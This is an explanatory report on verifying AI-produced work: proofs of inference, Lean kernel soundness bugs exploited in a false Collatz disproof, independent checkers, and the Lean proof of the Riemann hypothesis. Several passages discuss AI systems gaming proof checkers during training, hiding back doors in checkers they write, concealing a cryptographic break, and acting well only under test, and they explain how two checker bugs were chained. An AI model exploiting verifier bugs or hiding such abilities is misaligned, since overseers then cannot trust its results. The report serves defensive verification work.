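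These proofs were very slow to produce until recently. *DiFR* (2025) reports one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds for commitments. At one pass per token, a reply of 2,000 tokens would have taken weeks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

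By November 2026 the cost of a proof had dropped to cents. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole reply at once and is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the length and number of sequences. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, and a single processor core checks it in 19 seconds.

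Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which, unlike Sable, also hides the weights from the verifier. Sable would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one processor, using roughly 72 times the resources needed to run the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. However, Solberg points out that a proof covers only one output token by default.

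FlashProve's developers proved the protocol sound in the proof assistant Lean. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, but users would normally run a faster one written in C++. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, but this is only a sampled test of whether they match. Pogorelec adds that the developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

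### Exact and approximate proofs

Both systems replace the usual model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and a provider who wants a proof has to serve that version. Ordinary inference rounds its results, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles together, so there is no single exact answer to prove. In Sable, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

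Even with whole numbers, a check can accept a wrong total. In the sum-check example, a claimed total of 117 would have passed because 117 and 16 leave the same remainder modulo 101. A dishonest prover could exploit this to change the model's computation, so Solberg rules it out by proving limits on every quantity.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the ordinary arithmetic and checks a random sample of the computation, allowing for rounding. The sample is large enough that even a provider who retries 2^64 times has at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing a response that contains more bad computation than the limit allows. But the default limit is just under half, so a provider could skip 49% of the work on every response and always pass. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

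Song chose the default to catch large-scale cheating, such as substituting a smaller model to save money, and it may be enough for that. It offers little protection against an adversary who needs to change only one word, because the check does not detect small errors.

Even an exact proof establishes only which model produced the output. If the committed model gives false medical advice or writes a program with a hidden flaw, the proof is still valid. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a narrower use, in which an auditor confirms that the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested. This prevents one way of cheating on an evaluation, but it doesn't help with a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test, since the same weights produce both the good and the bad behavior.

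### When the cryptography fails

Freivalds' check and the sum-check protocol are sound against a prover with unlimited computing power. The short proofs used for inference are sound only if certain problems are too hard for the prover, such as finding two sets of data with the same hash. ZKProof (2020) cites strong evidence that interactive proofs with unconditional soundness cannot be this short for NP statements, the broad class of claims with certificates that can be checked efficiently.

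Nobody has proved these hardness assumptions. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the findings affect Sable and FlashProve, which build their commitments from hash functions, or zkLLM, which uses elliptic-curve cryptography.

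The joint statement says that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Their survival is evidence from past trials, like a long run of clean tests, and it is only as good as the attackers who have tried so far. An AI system that could break the scheme would have no reason to reveal that it could, and it could submit a proof of a false statement that the verifier would accept.

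## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture accepted by Lean

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate program that checks Lean proofs. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel that could have let through a proof of any statement, so it showed nothing about the conjecture.

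The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1, and mathematicians had been trying to settle it for nearly a century.

### From source code to proof term

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. Take the statement "if p and q are true, then q and p are true". A proof is a function that turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p":

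fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

Here h is a pair in which h.1 is a proof of p and h.2 is a proof of q. The function returns them in the opposite order. To check the proof, the kernel works out the type of each part and compares it with the type the statement requires. If someone wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would reject the term because its first part would be a proof of p, and the statement requires a proof of q there.

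The statement False is a type with no terms. Anyone with such a term could use it to build a term of any other type, so a kernel that accepts one proof of False can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

People rarely write whole terms by hand. They write shorter source code, with instructions such as "simplify" or "split into cases", and a program called the elaborator turns it into a full term. People can also extend the elaborator with their own programs, which is called metaprogramming. None of this has to be correct, because the kernel (the verifier) checks the finished term (the certificate).

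Few people could check the terms any other way. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

Building a Lean project also runs its author's code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that its writer, a mathematician whom Anthropic had asked to look at the Fermat proof, first put the proof in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine. It is safer to export the proof term to a file. The file is only data, so an independent checker can read it without running any of the project's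 code.

Lean's developers recommend different checks for honest and malicious proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* defines a malicious proof as one that goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. For an honest proof, it is enough to look for the double blue check marks in the editor. *The Blue Double Check Marks*, in the same reference, explains that these appear when the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement as the elaborator interpreted it.

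The developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious. The user writes the statement in a trusted environment. As the Lean Language Reference's *Gold Standard* explains, comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and exports the term. It then checks the export outside the sandbox, where the proof author's code can't interfere, using Lean's kernel, an external checker or both. Kumar's proof could pass these checks too.

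### What the kernel failed to check

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. A programmer defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes such a definition by generating an auxiliary type. At this step it lost some parameters that the definition never used, and so never checked them.

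On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) stresses that the bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. De Moura created Lean and is chief architect of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops it.

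Logicians have good evidence that Lean's logic is sound. Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's type theory is equiconsistent with ordinary set theory plus axioms asserting that certain very large sets exist, meaning that a contradiction in either system would produce one in the other. Equiconsistent systems can still prove different theorems, but *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that these two agree on which statements of second-order arithmetic are provable. Those are statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is one of them, so a valid Lean disproof would have implied a disproof in the extended set theory. However, the kernel's code did not follow the logic correctly.

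Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same parameters and would have rejected the faulty definition. Triggering it required a metaprogram that sent the definition straight to the kernel, so some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker has other ways around the elaborator. Soundness can't depend on an untrusted program refusing to build a bad term, so the kernel has to reject every bad term itself.

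Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could use that bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. Exporting a proof protects against the earlier bug but not the Collatz bug, because the Collatz bug was in the way the kernel read the definition itself, and the export still contained the faulty definition.

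### Two different bugs in one proof

Many Lean users had relied on a second checker as insurance. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that they hoped a bug in one checker would not be in the others. This seemed to mean that an attacker would need to find the same mistake in every checker.

Kumar's proof got past two checkers that had different bugs. The official kernel failed to check the unused parameters. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check them, but it failed to verify a type name in expressions that pick one part out of a structure. Because the official kernel left part of the proof unchecked, that part could contain whatever would trigger nanoda's bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that an attacker could combine the official bug with unrelated bugs in an external checker in this way.

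The insurance works much better against accidents. Suppose that each checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and that their mistakes are unrelated. An accidental error then gets past both about once in a million times. But an attacker doesn't submit faulty proofs at random. If F₁ is the set of invalid proofs that one checker accepts, and F₂ is the set that the other accepts, the attacker needs only a single proof in

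F₁ ∩ F₂.

The attacker chooses every part of the proof and can design it to belong to both sets, so the one-in-a-million probability does not describe this search.

A second checker still makes the attack harder, because both checkers must have an exploitable bug at the same time. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so anyone with the current version was safe. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if users keep every checker up to date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had become strong enough to find the Lean bug around then. If the model did use the report, publishing a fix can help an attacker target anyone who hasn't installed it yet.

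Checkers also vary in how independent they are. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had adapted the code for inductive types from that kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the two are likely to share some bugs and calls lean4lean "not really an independent implementation".

### The bug hunt

Before 2026, people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. But most of the proofs it had checked came from people who were trying to write valid ones. An AI system that searches for flaws submits very different inputs, so the small number of known bugs was weak evidence that the kernel would reject invalid proofs from such a system.

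After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. They found more programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in six sets of changes. Nanoda caught all of them, which is better evidence for using a second checker than the Collatz case alone. On August 24, de Moura published another postmortem, with "kernel soundness bug hunt" in its title.

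Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in the kernel of Rocq. Security advisories in August 2026 also reported soundness flaws in Rocq. One advisory, VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport*, describes a missing check in the part of Rocq that ensures recursive functions terminate, and rates it as medium severity. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz affair, recalls that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs. These bugs matter outside mathematics because Philipp's verification farm relies on Isabelle, and one of the LRAT checkers described earlier was proved sound in Rocq.

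The kernel is also only one part of the trusted base. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), Gopinathan describes feeding generated inputs to a compression program that had been proved correct in Lean. The test exposed a memory error (a buffer overflow) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof about the compression program did not cover the runtime.

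Lean can establish some facts by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel work through the calculation. While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company Trail of Bits found a low-level text-handling function whose logical definition and compiled version gave different answers for certain inputs. This mismatch was enough to produce a contradiction. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a tiny "proof" of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it.

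This was not a kernel bug, and users could detect the trick by listing the proof's axioms, because Lean records an extra axiom when a proof relies on compiled code. The developers fixed the memory problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Rechecking in a sandbox

In October 2026, Lean began to ship with a command called `lake check`. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the command exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. In "paranoid" mode, it also runs four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. This mode also runs a version of the official kernel that is designed to stop, rather than silently give a wrong answer, if its memory becomes corrupted.

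Because an exported proof is a fixed file, users can also recheck old proofs with a repaired kernel. This can expose invalid proofs that the faulty kernel accepted, without anyone having to question the AI system that wrote them or reproduce the conditions in which it worked.

Developers compare checkers on a public site called the Lean Kernel Arena. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. Declining an unsupported test doesn't count as a mistake. The Arena had five checkers in February 2026 (Breitner, 2026, *Kernel Arena Update*). By early December it had 36, including one written in the business language COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX.

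In late November, the Arena had 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones with a known right answer. These were the results for the five kernels that ship with Lean:

| Kernel | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs declined | Valid proofs rejected | Valid proofs declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Official | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| lean4lean | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| con-leche | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
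| con-ron | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

None of the five accepted an invalid proof, but nine of the other checkers accepted at least one. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, so separate programs can share a weakness, though some of the six are variants of one another, such as nanoclo and its Fortran version. Moreover, the Arena is a test suite. It includes regression tests for the Collatz exploit, but an attacker will look for an exploit the suite doesn't test for.

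Size is also becoming a problem. The mathematician who checked the Fermat proof for Anthropic ran out of memory and could compile it only after the company provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. External checkers can't yet handle developments that large, so the Lean FRO is working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

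### Checkers with proofs of their own

A proof about the kernel could rule out programming mistakes that nobody has thought to test for. Carneiro had been working on one for lean4lean for years, but at the time of the Collatz affair it did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

To find a faster route, Breitner asked Claude on July 30, two days after Gopinathan's report, to build a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. Like the certifying algorithms described earlier, it would have produced evidence for each proof it accepted. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but producing the evidence took too much extra work, and Breitner abandoned the approach.

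Con-leche, the checker that came out of this effort, instead has a general proof that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. An environment is all the definitions, axioms and theorems in an export. A model interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of the set for its type. False has no terms, so its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to include a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

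The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency. But mathematicians can state this assumption and study it separately, whereas the soundness of an unproved kernel depends on every line of its code.

The proof does not slow con-leche down. De Moura reports that it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on mathlib, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

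Since Claude wrote con-leche, an adversarial assessment has to consider that it may contain a back door, such as code that accepts a false proof when given a secret signal. Testing would probably miss it. But such a back door would make the consistency theorem false, and the official Lean kernel has checked the proof of that theorem. So nobody has to rely on Claude's honesty or on its account of what it wrote.

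Con-leche is supposed to protect users from bugs in the official kernel, but the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. An AI system that knew of another bug in the kernel could have used it to get a false theorem about its own checker accepted. Other checkers therefore have to check the proof too. The Arena's large tests include con-leche itself, and nanoda accepts it. Con-leche also accepts it, but this is not evidence of soundness, because a checker with a back door could approve itself. People also have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses to make sure that it means what they intend.

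A correct program can still go wrong if the compiler mistranslates it or the runtime has a bug. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime. Breitner then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions for a false proof to pass both. But con-ron's consistency follows from con-leche's, and the proof connecting them is also in Lean, so using both gives no extra protection against a mistake in the theorem or in the checking of those proofs.

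The new checkers were soon used on an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared in November. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean all accepted it.

### Whether AI systems cheat unasked

The Collatz case shows that a person working with AI can get a false proof accepted, but it isn't evidence that an AI system will try this on its own. The release notes credit Kumar with finding the kernel bug and showing how to combine it with the one in nanoda.

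Opinions differ on whether any AI system has exploited bugs in a proof checker without being asked. In December, Jason Rute (2025) told other Lean users in their online forum that AI might exploit quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable, and that this had been "rare so far". The tricks ranged from contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem to real soundness bugs. Breitner wrote the same month that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky. But in March 2026, de Moura held that AI systems had already exploited bugs in proof checkers without being told to.

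Breitner's experience is relevant because he maintains the Arena and reviews fixes to the kernel, but it covers only Lean and only attempts that reached him. AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and if a model learned to exploit a bug during training, outsiders might never hear of it. Some observers have wondered whether OpenAI found all its Lean bugs through a deliberate search or noticed some because a model was cheating in training. De Moura's account describes only the deliberate search.

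### A wager on the next false proof

Two people have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts within a year. One, who has a background in formal methods and cybersecurity but is not an expert on Lean, expects it to happen. The other, who writes and reviews metaprograms for mathlib, is betting against it. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity.

For the first bettor to win, someone has to publish an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result, and the proof has to pass comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers have to spend time examining and discussing it, and take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

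Both bettors expect people to find more soundness bugs, and neither trusts AI systems not to exploit them. They disagree about how well a false proof could be hidden. The bettor who expects a successful deception argues that training with rewards consistently produces models that cheat, and that Lean will come under a great deal of pressure from such models because it is valuable as a training tool. A model that learned to beat both Lean and the systems monitoring it would probably be good at deceiving people too.

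The other bettor argues that such exploits are brittle. An investigator can load the exported proof in a fresh copy of Lean, without running the author's code, and examine it in many ways. The faulty definition in the Collatz proof, for example, causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary source code. An attacker would need a proof that looks normal under every test, including tests that investigators invent after seeing it. This argument is strong when the proof is short, but the exploit and the proof around it can both be large, and AI systems can now write tens of millions of lines.

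Kumar's proof was a poor test of human scrutiny. Gopinathan's report came three days after the proof was published, but the bettor who expects a deception concedes that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. A sudden disproof of a famous conjecture also invites suspicion. A false proof of something most experts already believe would attract less suspicion, especially if the false step were a minor lemma in a very long project.

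The bettor who trusts the investigators admits to having said little about another danger. A proof can be valid and pass every kernel while its formal statement differs subtly from the theorem its author claims to have proved.

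## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with no comments and no paper explaining the argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

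The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s). When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum of 1/n^s over all positive whole numbers n. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. These other zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value, so thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

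Nobody could check the proof by reading it. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge admitted, in a four-page note published with the code, to not having mastered large parts of the argument. The note said that a written draft was more than 250,000 pages long. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later said that this number was a joke and that the draft was about 60,000 pages. One expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

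Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, the mathematician who had compiled the Fermat proof for Anthropic, published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean project. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them as follows:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
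- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on compilation, matching and kernel bugs, but a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

### A wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean definition that looks like this theorem. It says that

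for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean compiles the definition without errors, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version must require a, b and c to be positive.

The mistake would do little harm if someone tried to prove the faulty version, because no valid proof exists and the author would eventually find out why the attempt failed. But if the user asked an AI system to prove or disprove it, the system could answer with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, and every sound checker would accept this as a disproof of something named "FermatsLastTheorem".

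A mistake that makes a formal statement too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it too strong, because a weaker statement is easier to prove, while people usually notice an overly strong one when nobody can prove it. In February 2026, Terence Tao warned that subtle errors in a formal statement can let someone prove a claim "on a technicality", particularly if AI wrote the statement as well as the proof.

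### What Mathlib's statement says

Alpöge did not have to write a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one. It says that for every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2.

The second condition excludes the zeros at negative even numbers. Starting the natural numbers at zero is correct here, since n = 0 gives −2. The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but has a value in Lean. Functions that are undefined somewhere are inconvenient to work with in Lean, so programmers give them an arbitrary "junk" value at the missing points. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0.

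*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a "somewhat embarrassing episode" over this point. When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it left out the condition that s is not 1. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem in the discussion that followed. The junk value of ζ(1) had come from a division by zero in an earlier step of the construction, not from anyone's choice, and if that value happened to be zero, the statement would be trivially false.

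Loeffler and Stoll calculated the value as (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is about 0.577. This is about −0.977, not zero, so the first version was correct by luck. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* adds a Lean proof that the versions with and without the extra condition are equivalent.

This history is one reason to trust the statement. Experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it, and they had raised and settled a real doubt about it before Alpöge's release. Mathlib also contains proofs of many known facts about its zeta function, including Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6 and the equation relating ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). A faulty definition would probably not satisfy them all.

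It also mattered that Alpöge and Claude had to prove a statement that other people had already written. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can search for wording that looks right but is easier to prove. Alpöge and Claude could in principle have exploited an existing mistake in the statement, but they could not have introduced one.

### The statements that came with the release

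Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis in slightly different notation. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed among the remainders left by a given divisor. Mathlib had definitions of these functions, but the release supplied its own statements about their zeros, so people had to read those statements from scratch.

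Artificial Wasteland counts only 19 lines for all five statements, including Mathlib's, and explains what the conditions do. Under one of the new theorems, any zero whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. The word "strictly" is essential, because some Dirichlet L-functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0. If the range had included 0, the theorem would have been false and nobody could have proved it. A range of 1/4 to 3/4 would have made the theorem true but weaker, and only a reader would have noticed, because all the software would have accepted it.

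The name of a result can also be broader than its statement. Alpöge announced a proof of the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", but as Sutherland notes, the name here refers only to Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use it for much larger families of functions.

### How people checked the code

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files by the afternoon of the release. Dozens of other people reported doing the same and getting an identical file when they exported the proof. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) describes a build that took 52 hours on a 20-core machine.

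Successful compilation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Maier points out that some of the code skips the checks Lean normally makes before a definition reaches the kernel, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The false Collatz disproof exploited a kernel bug in the same way. A project could also redefine a familiar term. If its files defined the "zeta function" to equal 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros, and the "Riemann hypothesis" would follow immediately.

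To rule this out, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statements with their proofs left blank. They then compared the challenge with what Alpöge's code proves, using comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for possibly malicious proofs. A separate program, a mode of the con-leche checker, made the same comparison. Both tools compare the definitions a theorem depends on as well as its wording, so the exported challenge has 51,692 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms), although the statements take up only a few lines. Both confirmed the match. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

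People ran several proof checkers on the exported file, which is about 62 gigabytes unpacked. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three minutes. Lean's list of axioms showed that the theorems depend only on the three that mathematicians routinely use in Lean, so nobody had added the conclusion as an axiom.

The certification came before some of the slowest checks had finished. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. But according to Maier's account of the following morning, neither the official kernel's run on the full export nor the last stage of the comparator run had reached a verdict. By then the official kernel had accepted every compiled file individually, and several independent checkers had accepted the export, so the unfinished runs left little doubt. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that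 came with Lean had given no verdict because they did not support one of the definitions, but a newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems of only about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the rewritten proof passed comparator in paranoid mode, with all six kernels, in five hours. Rubinstein had to run this without the sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

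The new proof uses a later version of Mathlib. The five statements read the same in both versions, but some definitions they indirectly depend on have changed, and Sutherland has not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. Nobody has suggested that they differ in meaning, but a reader who has checked the wording of a statement still relies on the definitions behind it.

### An objection to the inside of the proof

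A critic named Nielsen read the code and argued that it proves only the tautology that the Riemann hypothesis equals the Riemann hypothesis. At one point the proof requires a certain geometric condition, and the code defines this condition as "True", so it holds automatically.

Schiller confirmed that the empty condition is there but showed why it does not invalidate the proof. A record might contain two entries, a proof of "True" and a proof that 5 = 2 + 3. The first entry is useless but harmless, because anyone can still extract the second and use it. A valid proof may likewise contain any number of pointless steps. If a step did depend on real geometric information, "True" could not supply it, and the kernel would reject the proof at that step.

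Schiller also traced what happens to the empty condition. The proof depends, directly or indirectly, on 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items. The code creates a proof of the condition once and then passes it along, and Schiller found no step that takes it apart to extract information. The search could have missed indirect uses, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on the search. Nielsen's claim that the code proves only a tautology is also mistaken, because "the Riemann hypothesis equals itself" is a different statement from the Riemann hypothesis, and the kernel would not accept a proof of one as a proof of the other.

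The objection would have been fatal if the empty definition had been part of the statement. A reader therefore has to understand every definition the statement depends on, but can ignore the millions of lines used only in the proof.

### Statements that are hard to read

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already had the zeta function. Other theorems require new definitions, sometimes thousands of lines of them. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The theorem sorts these groups into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. In 2026, an AI system built by the company Axiom proved it in Lean. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of these are definitions that a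 reader would have to check. Most of the sporadic groups were not yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked their new definitions.

Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If the definitions had left out one of the sporadic groups, that group would be a counterexample and the theorem would be unprovable. But a proof doesn't rule out the opposite mistake. If the definition of a sporadic group were so loose that it also covered groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so an adversary would choose that kind of mistake. A proof from an honest system with no reason to prefer either kind is fairly good evidence that the statement is correct.

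The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, is longer still. A version submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Because the statement comes without a proof, it lacks even the evidence that supports Axiom's definitions.

Sometimes the formal statement is not meant to be the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result and adds that OpenAI never claimed the code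 covered everything. But a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered the whole proof.

A written argument can diverge from the Lean proof of the same theorem. OpenAI had earlier announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time, and it published both a written proof and a Lean proof. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean check supports the result but does not show whether the written argument works. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof.

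### Trust without understanding

Most of the experts who commented in the first days trusted the result without understanding it. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the risk of something fishy was "approximately zero", according to Maier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, though he thought it would take years to distill the ideas. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

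In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede think that people should be able to understand and share a proof. They argue that traditional proofs have a special authority because a mathematician can, in principle, go through one alone and see for themselves that the conclusion follows. Someone who can't follow the argument has to rely on a report that it is correct.

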